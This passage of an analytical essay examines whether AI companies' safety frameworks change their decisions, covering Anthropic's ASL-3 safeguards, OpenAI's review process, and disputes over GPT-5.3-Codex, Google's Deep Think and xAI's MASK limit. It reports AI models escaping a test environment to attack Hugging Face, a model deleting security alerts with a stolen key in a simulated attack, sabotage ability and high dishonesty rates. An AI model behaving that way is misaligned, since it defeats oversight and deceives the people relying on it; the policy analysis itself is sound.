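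An incident is perhaps the most obvious other cause of a delay. Companies often stop to fix things after a leak or an attack, with or without a framework. If the expensive delay in the example had started a week after a serious leak, it might be only twice as likely under a framework that mattered as under one that didn't, and the belief that the framework mattered would fall from 81% to 46%. The repairs can help separate the two causes. A company responding to the leak will fix whatever leaked, while a company following its framework will also finish the safeguards the framework requires, including those unrelated to the leak.

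Government pressure is harder to see because officials can apply it in private, and it can also follow an incident. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* describes how the White House reportedly turned to restricting Anthropic's models in 2026 after unauthorised people gained access to restricted models and others found ways around the safeguards on public ones. A customer who loses access to a model can't tell from that alone whether the company or the government made the decision. Letters and meeting records from before the decision would help show which of them did.

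A company that says it delayed a model for safety may have delayed it because the model performed worse than a competitor's. Safety is the more flattering explanation, and both may be partly true. An investigator should find out what the engineers did during the delay. If most of them spent it training the model to write better code, safety was probably not the main reason.

A company that is short of computing power may restrict a large model because it can't serve many customers. In that case, access should widen when a new data centre opens or when engineers make the model need less computing power. If the company restricted the model because of its safety framework, access should widen when the safeguards pass their tests, even if computing power is still scarce.

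A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful the model is. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 Anthropic described its Mythos model as too powerful for public release and restricted it to roughly 50 vetted partners. A wish for publicity could explain such an announcement, but it is a less convincing explanation for months of lost sales, and it can't explain a delay the company tried to keep quiet.

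These causes can work together, so it is misleading to look for a single reason. It is often easier to count the weeks of delay that the framework could have added. If a chip shortage alone would have delayed a model by three weeks, and the company released it seven weeks late, the framework accounts for at most four of those weeks. Someone at the company may well know how long the shortage alone would have delayed the release, because staff plan for such shortages.

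### Comparisons among a dozen companies

Process tracing uses evidence from within a single case. Comparing several cases would be a useful check. There are three natural ways to do this, but none works very well with so few companies.

The simplest approach is to compare a company before and after it adopts a framework, but much else has changed since 2023. Models have become far more capable, competition has intensified and governments have started to pass laws, so a company might test more carefully in 2026 than in 2022 whatever it had promised. Zhu made a similar comparison for California's law on safety frameworks, which took effect in January 2026. Companies failed to clearly disclose 60% of significant changes in revisions before that date and 67% in revisions after it. Zhu rightly draws no conclusion about the law's effect, because there were only three revisions in the first group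 and five in the second.

Self-selection complicates comparisons between companies, as it did in the chemical industry. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on how well their public disclosures matched their promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Membership may have helped, but those six are also among the largest and most closely watched developers, and they have more staff to document what they do.

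The small number of companies also makes comparisons difficult. Suppose six companies have strict frameworks and six have loose ones. Over two years, four of the strict companies and two of the loose ones delay a model for safety reasons. If strictness had no effect and six of the twelve companies were going to delay a model anyway, chance alone would put at least four of them in the strict group about 28% of the time. The chance of at least five would be about 4%. Even these figures assume that the companies act independently, but they copy each other's policies and watch each other's launches.

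The most promising comparison is between models just above and just below a threshold. Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more on a test. A model that scores 49 is about as dangerous as one that scores 51, so a company acting out of general caution would treat them alike. If the company delays only the second model until safeguards are in place, the framework is almost certainly the reason.

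Few frameworks set such a clear threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research included a doubling of the pace as an example until the company removed the number. Most companies also combine test scores with expert judgement, and each has released only a few models that came anywhere near a threshold.

The company's incentives can also distort the comparison. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. If managers act on that incentive, some models recorded as just below the threshold will belong above it. The comparison could then show the company applying safeguards to every model above the threshold, even though the framework's main effect was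 on how staff read the test results. An unusually large number of models just below a threshold would be a warning sign, but with so few models it would be hard to distinguish from coincidence.

### The internal records that would help most

The strongest evidence is probably in documents that companies already produce for their own purposes, such as launch plans. Researchers could compare the plan from the day before a test result arrives with the plan from a few days after. The company's competitors, finances and chip supply will hardly have changed in between, so if the launch date, customers or features have changed, the test result is the most likely reason.

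But a company without a framework might also react to an alarming result. To find out what the framework added, an investigator would need dated memos from the people who made the decision. The most useful memos would record which options they considered, the downsides of each, and whether anyone proposed launching anyway. If someone did, and a colleague stopped them by pointing to the framework, that comes close to proof that the framework changed the decision. Early drafts and ordinary emails are better evidence than a polished final memo, since people who expect an auditor to read a document tend to write it for the auditor.

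*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes several promises by companies to keep records of this kind. At Amazon, staff must report any model that exceeds a threshold to the senior executive for the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, promises internal reports on its test results at least every six months. These reports should show what leaders knew and when, but may not show what they would have done otherwise.

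Budgets can show whether safety work got resources that other teams wanted. The total alone can mislead, because a developer that doubles its testers' computing time while tripling its computing power has cut the testers' share by a third. It would be better to compare what the testers asked for with what they received, especially in the month before a launch, and to see whose work was cut back when there wasn't enough computing time for everyone.

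A log of exceptions would show how a company applies its framework when doing so is inconvenient. Each entry should record who asked to skip a test or launch with an unfinished safeguard, who agreed, on what conditions, and whether anyone later checked that staff had met them. Over several years, the log would also reveal the kind of drift Vaughan found at NASA. An empty log is hard to interpret, since staff may have followed every rule or made exceptions without asking permission.

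Outsiders have seen few of these records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the shortage of outside assessments partly to a lack of public information and standard external audits. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies explain their actions soon after making a commitment, for example in a report six months later, and say whether they would have acted differently without it. These explanations would help, but readers would have to take the company's word for them unless someone could compare them with the launch plans.

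If a company opens its files, the investigator should choose which decisions to examine, because the company would naturally pick the delay it is proudest of. The investigator should ask for every major launch over two or three years, or a random sample if there are too many, including launches that went ahead on time.

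## How a safety framework enters the work of an AI company

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their procedures for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped carry out Anthropic's policy, has described in unusual detail what one of its requirements made people do.

### From a test score to a launch at OpenAI

A company first decides whether its framework applies. Under its 2025 rules, OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, any agent that significantly advances what AI can do (even if only OpenAI staff will use it), and any update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. When staff can't tell whether the rules cover a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

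A test score above the warning level doesn't automatically put a model over a threshold, because the group also considers other evidence, such as how reliable the test is. If a model looks likely to cross, OpenAI promises to start work on the safeguards before the group formally decides. This may be the procedure's most useful promise, because a good safeguard can take months to build, and a committee that meets two weeks before a launch can realistically ask only for what engineers have nearly finished.

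Staff also choose how to measure each safeguard and what score it has to reach. For example, they could measure how long the company takes to block a new jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. OpenAI expects most launches to reuse earlier safeguards with little new testing, which is efficient but can turn a careful review into a formality. A filter that worked on a chatbot might be useless on an agent that can order laboratory supplies. OpenAI's rules call for a new assessment after a significant change like that, but someone has to notice that the old report no longer applies.

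OpenAI also gave safety drills a lower priority in 2025, preferring to have people attack its safeguards continuously. Continuous attacks probably test a filter better than a drill would, but they don't give staff practice in responding when the filter fails.

The advisory group has little formal power over what happens next. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group promises to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and leadership controls the budget for carrying them out.

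Only the board can overrule the chief executive, by reversing a decision or ordering a different one. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. In 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher and former employee, to the committee. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* says the committee can approve or refuse the release of new systems, a more direct role than the 2025 framework sets out. A director who can read a test report critically is less likely to be reassured by a summary, but still needs to see the report before the launch.

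OpenAI's advisory group has no veto, but it can still have influence if other people hear its advice. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the material is highly sensitive, so a chief executive who overrules the group has to expect colleagues to find out. The public is told less, since OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model but not the group's advice.

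Who prepares the evidence also matters. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company replied that it has separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all under its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin worries that no single team now assesses all the risks together. Specialists may well assess their own subjects better, but Jain and the advisory group must spot dangers that cross subjects, such as a model that can hack its way out of the environment where biologists are testing it.

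Most of this procedure takes effect late, when OpenAI has paid to train the model and wants to sell it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for an earlier check. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. At publication, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. Stopping at that stage would save the cost of the rest of the run, so a company might consider an unwelcome finding more fairly than it would a week before launch.

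### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic gives more of the responsibility to one person. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, interprets the policy in doubtful cases and oversees whether the work has enough resources. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. This review could be important because a safety rule is much easier to apply before the company has promised a large customer something that breaks it.

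The company's main safety document is now the risk report, in which it argues how large the risks from its models are, given the safeguards in place. Internal experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the officer approve it. They then share the report, their decisions and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust, an oversight body whose members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, can appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

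The board and the trust usually learn of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already make the world dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report first. This adds a check on an argument that almost any developer could use to justify almost any launch.

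Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each model. A significantly more capable model gets its own analysis when it is publicly released. The risk report works more like a regular inspection than a condition for launch. It is the officer who could delay a launch, by withholding approval.

Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they like, to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to take it to a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. In March 2026 it published a revised version of these rules that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

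These channels are good for catching broken rules, but an employee who thinks a test is useless has no breach to report if colleagues ran it as promised. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year has the same limit by design, since it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Auditors for Responsible Care, a chemical industry program, carried out similar reviews, with no measurable effect on pollution.

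Every step in the two companies' procedures could change a decision, or could produce a document and nothing else.

| Step | It can bind if | It becomes paperwork if |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff fix the warning score in advance and test the model at full strength | They repeat old tests because they are quick to run |
| Classification | Doubtful cases get the stricter safeguards | Every high score gets an explanation and no further study |
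| Safeguards | Staff choose the pass mark before measuring | A new product inherits a report written for a different one |
| Internal advice | Advisers see the launch plan while it can still change | They receive a finished plan the night before |
| Leadership's decision | Colleagues can see what the advisers recommended | The company has already announced the date |
| Board oversight | Directors hear early enough to reverse the decision | They get a summary after the launch |
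| Publication | Staff know they will have to explain any weakening | They paste new scores into the last model's report |

### What it took to switch on ASL-3

The best-documented case of a framework changing a company's work is ASL-3, Anthropic's third level of safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It published its plans for the safeguards that more dangerous models would need at the same time, in October 2024.

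The plan had four layers. Access controls would allow looser filters for vetted customers. Classifiers would screen questions and answers in real time. A slower system would look for anything the classifiers missed, using a cheap model to scan large amounts of text and a stronger one to examine whatever seemed suspicious. Finally, staff would search for new jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it believed it could no longer adequately show that its newest model posed little risk of helping people make weapons. By then its engineers had been building the safeguards for at least seven months, as one would expect if the company meant to keep its promise.

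In an account published in February 2026, Karnofsky says he believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks for the most dangerous chemical and biological uses better than they would without the policy or something very much like it. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to do so. But he thinks much of the policy's contribution came later, in getting the rest of the company to cooperate.

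Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude to customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and update them whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, and somebody had to decide who deserved an exemption. Anthropic also had to make sure that other companies offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. The people involved had different managers, priorities and ideas about what was dangerous. A single gap could have undermined their work, because someone trying to make a weapon could have used the one platform without classifiers.

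Karnofsky thinks that without the policy only some people would have made the goal a priority, and the protection would have been poor. With the policy, everyone knew the company had publicly set the goal and its leaders supported it. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company and met regularly with the departments. Anyone who put the goal at risk could expect an argument, and perhaps a complaint to someone more senior.

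This is milder than the forcing function Anthropic had hoped for, in which a missing safeguard would delay a launch. Karnofsky doesn't report that a launch ever waited for the classifiers, so his account isn't evidence that the policy delayed a model. He thinks the policy worked mostly by making the goal common knowledge, and he doubts that people ever sacrificed all their other objectives to it. The policy clearly affected working practice, and also strategy to the extent that it moved researchers and engineers from other projects.

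Writing a public report on the safeguards also helped. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that collecting the information in one place showed where the company was weakest. Afterwards, when someone wanted to loosen a filter or grant an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Power worried that staff would organise their work around what they have to report. Doing so seems to have been useful here, because the report covered something important and people expected to have to defend it.

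### Better locks, perhaps on the wrong doors

Karnofsky's view of the security work is more mixed. ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft, and the policy prompted a concerted effort across the company. Anthropic expanded its security capacity faster, which he thinks was good. It also worked hard to limit how much data can leave its systems. Model weights are enormous files, so such a limit makes them slow to steal and gives staff time to notice. He considers this a reasonable but debatable bet.

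He worries about what the company neglected in the meantime. Ordinary security consists of many small, tedious improvements that protect against many kinds of attack, and he suspects that Anthropic underinvested in them because the policy drew attention to the weights. He takes some of the blame, having emphasised the weights himself. If he is right, Anthropic complied with its policy but spent part of its security effort in the wrong place, much as Bromley and Powell would have predicted.

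Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required preventing even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks the company probably met that lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

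The company's reason was that a weapon-maker would be far more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal the model, and that few employees would be capable of the theft anyway. This argument is sensible, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, because by May the company also needed a standard it could meet. By contrast, everyone seems to have agreed on the goal for the classifiers, which may be why the policy worked better there.

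### What compliance work costs

Safety staff often do most of the work that a safety policy creates, and Karnofsky warns that this can divert them from what should be their top priorities. For example, a biologist might spend a month documenting that last year's filter still works instead of finding out whether next year's model needs a different one, and the company's safety budget would be the same either way.

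He also warns that people who must carry out a rule they find unreasonable may try hard to satisfy its letter while ignoring its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general. He therefore wants companies to reduce risk as much as they can for each unit of "business pain". A critic could reply that a company allowed to decide how much pain is reasonable will usually choose a small amount. But employees probably won't do good work under a rule they all consider pointless, however strict it looks from outside.

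Anthropic's records from before Karnofsky joined full-time contain some evidence for the first warning. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

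Checking the dates would have been enough to catch the late tests. The missing techniques mattered more because leaving them out could make a model look less capable than it was, although Anthropic judged the actual risk to be low. The company also concluded that the three-month deadline was part of the problem, since it had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. It extended the interval to six months. Anthropic may have been learning from experience or giving itself more time, and telling which would require checking whether the later tests were better.

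Some safeguards also use a lot of computing power. After OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI introduced new monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Accepting this recurring overhead suggests a serious commitment, but the monitoring followed an embarrassing incident, so it is weak evidence of what the framework would have achieved on its own.

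### How far to trust an insider

Karnofsky was well placed to see what happened. He began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after its adoption, joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job, and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer. His account names particular tasks and explains why each was difficult, and an outsider with access to the company's records could check much of it. He also admits that he isn't sure the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it got. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and after a well-funded randomised trial, he wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

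Karnofsky is far from neutral, though. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, so he has a reason to believe they achieved something. He also led the 2026 revision, and had been pushing for it since February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. His criticisms of the old policy therefore go against his interests less than they might seem to, since every flaw in it is a reason to adopt the new one. He says the old policy worked well when its goals were achievable and badly when they were too strict, which is what we would expect from someone who wrote a more flexible policy.

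That doesn't make it false. Karnofsky's doubts about whether the jailbreak work was worthwhile are probably the most credible part, because they weaken his best example of success. His claim that the policy made the difference needs the most caution. Anthropic notes that some other companies now have similar classifiers for biological weapons, so it might have built its own anyway. But those companies may have been following Anthropic's example, and Karnofsky's claim is about how well the classifiers work, not just whether they exist. A 2024 engineering plan with a lower target, which managers then raised because of the policy, would strongly support his claim.

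The cost of the filters is also uncertain. In February 2026 Anthropic described the costs of ASL-3 as reasonable. That autumn its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed aggressive biological filtering among the decisions he cited in the company's defence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Figures for lost customers and the computing power the classifiers use would be better evidence than either of the company's statements.

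### Whether it works without a threat

Karnofsky thinks a forcing function works best when its goal is ambitious but achievable. The classifiers were such a goal, but the safeguards for the next levels were not, because they seemed to require protection against attackers with the resources of a government. He saw none of the urgency that had gone into ASL-3. Staff could either take on projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

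Anthropic now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with dates. The company does not promise to delay a model if it misses them. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be enough to get the work done, but he calls this an open question.

The early results are encouraging, although some of the goals were easy. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than getting a result from it, and the company has since set more detailed goals for the projects. A harder goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company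 met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early.

That is a real technical achievement, and it happened without anyone threatening to delay a launch. But Anthropic already had a method in mind when it set the goal and was moderately confident of succeeding, and finding more jailbreaks doesn't require delaying a release. A goal that the company can meet only by taking engineers off a product that is already late would be a harder test.

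## How companies apply unclear thresholds when a release is at stake

An if-then commitment takes effect only when someone decides that its condition is met. Deciding this is difficult when test results are unclear or the commitment is ambiguous.

### Tests that show neither safety nor danger

Anthropic ran into this problem with biological weapons. As long as a model failed simple tests of biological knowledge, the company could argue that the model would be little use to someone making a weapon. By February 2026 its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so that argument no longer worked. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, since such tests are a poor measure of practical laboratory skill. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

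Anthropic supported a slower, extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If a trial takes nine months and the company releases a stronger model every three months, a reassuring result would be weak evidence about the model now on sale, though a worrying one would still be useful because the newer models are probably at least as capable as the one tested.

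Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards without proof that its models had crossed the threshold. This was cautious, but the company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act. A company that isn't sure its own model needs expensive safeguards will struggle to persuade rivals to accept them.

Companies would still need judgement even with better tests, because thresholds also contain words that no test can define. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for hacking covers models that can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so someone has to decide whether a typical hospital's network is reasonably hardened.

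### The pressure to find that a model falls short

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has said that under the old version he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the capabilities described in its next thresholds and that the safeguards were on track. Those capabilities were more dangerous help with weapons and the automation of AI research. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky also thought a pause would do the public little good. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

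His account of the pressure is believable because companies rarely like their staff to admit to it, although it also supported his case for dropping the promise to pause. His reassurance is harder to assess because ambiguous evidence allows more than one reasonable judgment, so a company could choose the convenient one every time without ever being unreasonable.

Suppose a company has to classify ten borderline models over several years, and the evidence about each is evenly balanced. If it decided each case by tossing a coin, it would probably find that about five had crossed the threshold, and the chance of finding none would be about one in a thousand. A company that finds none has been resolving doubts in its own favour, even if it can defend each decision. To detect this pattern, outsiders need to see a series of decisions, including the ones that nobody complained about.

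Anthropic's caution over biological weapons is only weak evidence that it would resist pressure to release a model when other thresholds are involved. It had spent months building the biological safeguards and later described their cost as reasonable, but admitting that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds would have cost far more.

### Telling a breach from a narrow reading

A company commits a plain breach if it does something its commitment clearly rules out. It adopts a narrow reading if the words allow its interpretation but a stricter one is more natural. A commitment is honestly ambiguous if informed readers with no stake in the answer disagree about what it means, and the company would have interpreted it the same way even if that had been inconvenient. Nobody can observe that last condition directly, but an interpretation the company publishes before it has any test results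 is more credible than one it publishes on launch day.

The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has compiled several disputed cases. Gallagher summarises them for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and concludes that companies tend to put launches ahead of their safety commitments when the two conflict. The companies' documents support much of her account but also show some errors in it.

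### OpenAI and the safeguards for a skilled hacker

OpenAI's 2025 framework lists four requirements for a model with High hacking ability. One is to have safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) when OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale. The requirement mentions no further condition, but the column next to it, which explains the danger, does. It describes models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

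On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It passed the warning level on all three of the company's hacking tests and succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on networks. OpenAI couldn't be certain that the model had High hacking ability, but treated it as High, the first time it had done so for hacking. The company had spent months building safeguards against misuse by customers but had much less in place against misalignment. Staff monitored the model's use inside the company only after the fact. OpenAI concedes in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report its framework calls for.

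OpenAI argued that it didn't need the report. It wrote in the system card that it had recently realised the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests that the company uses as proxies. Internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had agreed. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy.

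The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and therefore a new California law that requires large developers to follow their frameworks. The group argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

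OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the explanation of the danger that the safeguards are meant to prevent, so the rule may well have been written with autonomous models in mind. But an appendix to the framework lists five arguments that OpenAI could make to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, and the first is that the model can't act autonomously. The appendix suggests tests for long-range autonomy as evidence. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI could have written the report and made that argument.

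OpenAI would then have needed the robust tests that it says it doesn't have. Under the more natural reading, the lack of tests is a reason to put other safeguards in place, whereas OpenAI's reading lets the company go ahead as long as it has seen no good evidence of autonomy. OpenAI had also decided in 2025 to study long-range autonomy without setting a threshold for it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary written at the time, objected that autonomy was emerging too quickly to be left without a threshold.

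The evidence about what GPT-5.3-Codex could do was mixed:

- It solved none of the tasks in one outside laboratory's test of planning multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.
- Government testers in the United States saw it make progress on difficult hacking problems over tens of hours.
- In one simulated attack it set off alarms, found a key in a log and used it to delete the alerts.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it rarely deceived but was much better at sabotage than any model Apollo had tested before.

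Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied partly on inability, but the company also cited signs that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

This reading looks narrow and hard to reconcile with the list of requirements. If early drafts showed that the framework was always meant to require both conditions, honest ambiguity would be a better description. OpenAI was also inconsistent in its caution. It treated the model as High without proof, which required misuse safeguards it already had, but it wanted evidence of autonomy before applying a requirement for which it lacked adequate safeguards.

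Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The incident shows that in February the danger the safeguards were meant for was only about five months away, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability then.

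The incident also started a dispute about the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had probably crossed the threshold, but granted that the flaws they used may not have been severe enough to meet this criterion. A model can also reach the threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. That seems closer to what happened, though people could still dispute that the attack was new or that Hugging Face was well defended. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether it considered the models Critical, and promised a technical report after its review.

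### Google and the Deep Think update

Gallagher quotes Google's Frontier Safety Framework as requiring new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

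A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this model. If so, the public had access to a new frontier model for a week while Google cited tests of the old one.

The jump in the score would count as a material increase under almost any reading, but it probably overstates how much the update itself changed, because Gallagher compares Deep Think with the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro rather than with the previous version of Deep Think. A higher score on abstract puzzles is a good reason to check whether a model has become better at making weapons, though it doesn't show that it has.

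It is harder to tell whether Google did check, because the words Gallagher quotes require Google to run evaluations but not to publish them. If Google ran the further evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise without showing anyone the results. Its first answer does sound like a narrow reading of the promise, in which a new mode of an old model needs no new tests. The second answer would make that reading unnecessary, but Google gave it only after a follow-up question and described no results.

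Gallagher's theory about the new model is plausible, but it rests mainly on the timing. A breach is possible, but the evidence doesn't establish one. Google could settle most of the question by disclosing which model Deep Think used on 12 February, what tests it ran on that version and when it finished them.

### xAI and a limit on lying

xAI (2025) published a framework on 20 August 2025 with an unusually precise limit on dishonesty. It would accept the risk of deploying a model if the model's dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK asks a model a question neutrally, then puts it under pressure to lie and checks whether it contradicts its own earlier answer. Its public version has more than 1,000 examples, according to *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*.

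Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model that was already available to customers. xAI said the result did not currently pose serious concerns because it didn't expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. It suggested that its safety training, which teaches the model to answer any question that doesn't show clear criminal intent, might be partly responsible. xAI also found the model weaker than its predecessor, Grok 4, on every test in biology, chemistry and hacking, and judged the overall risk to be low.

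Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when the model acts as an agent, as coding models do. A coding agent that lies about having tested its work can leave a fault in software that thousands of people use, whereas a chatbot's lie about history may mislead one reader.

xAI's own documents also weaken its defence. The limit contains no exception for coding models, and the model card explains that xAI ran the MASK test because people could use the model for general chat. However, another passage in the framework allows that, for a particular type of release, the benefits may outweigh the risks that one benchmark identifies. Gallagher doesn't mention this passage, and describes the limit as a flat ban on deployment. She also reports that xAI argued the threshold didn't apply. In fact, the model card never mentions the threshold.

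xAI could have invoked the exception and explained what the benefits were. It didn't, so this is the closest of the three cases to a plain breach. The score was too far above 50% for chance to explain it, and no reasonable reader could think that 71.9% was less than half.

The breach may not have made anyone less safe. The model was weaker than one xAI had already released. The critical commentary *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. If that is right, xAI could have kept its promise without reducing that risk. Still, it is discouraging that the company ignored such a lenient limit within a week of publishing it.

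Critics could identify this breach quickly because xAI had published a numerical threshold and its model's score. The argument about OpenAI depends on how to read two columns of a table together, and nobody outside Google can tell whether it ran the right tests. A company that wants to avoid accusations therefore has a reason to write vague thresholds, even though clear ones are more useful to everyone else.

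In November xAI released Grok 4.1, whose Thinking version had a dishonesty rate of 49%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. xAI therefore complied with the limit, though narrowly. If its staff asked the model about 1,000 questions once each, the margin of error would be roughly three percentage points, and the true rate could easily be above 50%. Gallagher mistakenly calls the 49% an honesty rate, which would suggest that the model lied about half the time or more and had probably broken the limit.

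Grok 4.1 scored 49%, compared with 43% for Grok 4, so it was less honest than the older model but still acceptable under the framework. A single limit gives a company no reason to improve a model that is already just below it. The limit may still have influenced this release. Engineers might have trained an early version that scored 55% to lie less, in which case the commitment changed their work. Or they might have run the test several times and reported the lowest score, which would have changed only the model card. Dated scores for earlier versions would show which of these happened, or whether the model scored 49% the first time.

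## How companies revise their commitments, and what happens when law requires them

A company that finds a commitment too demanding can rewrite it. The most disputed change so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's pledge to pause.

### What Anthropic removed and what it added

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew the company's ability to follow the safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage. Under later wording, Anthropic could deploy a model if the model's abilities were well short of the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place.

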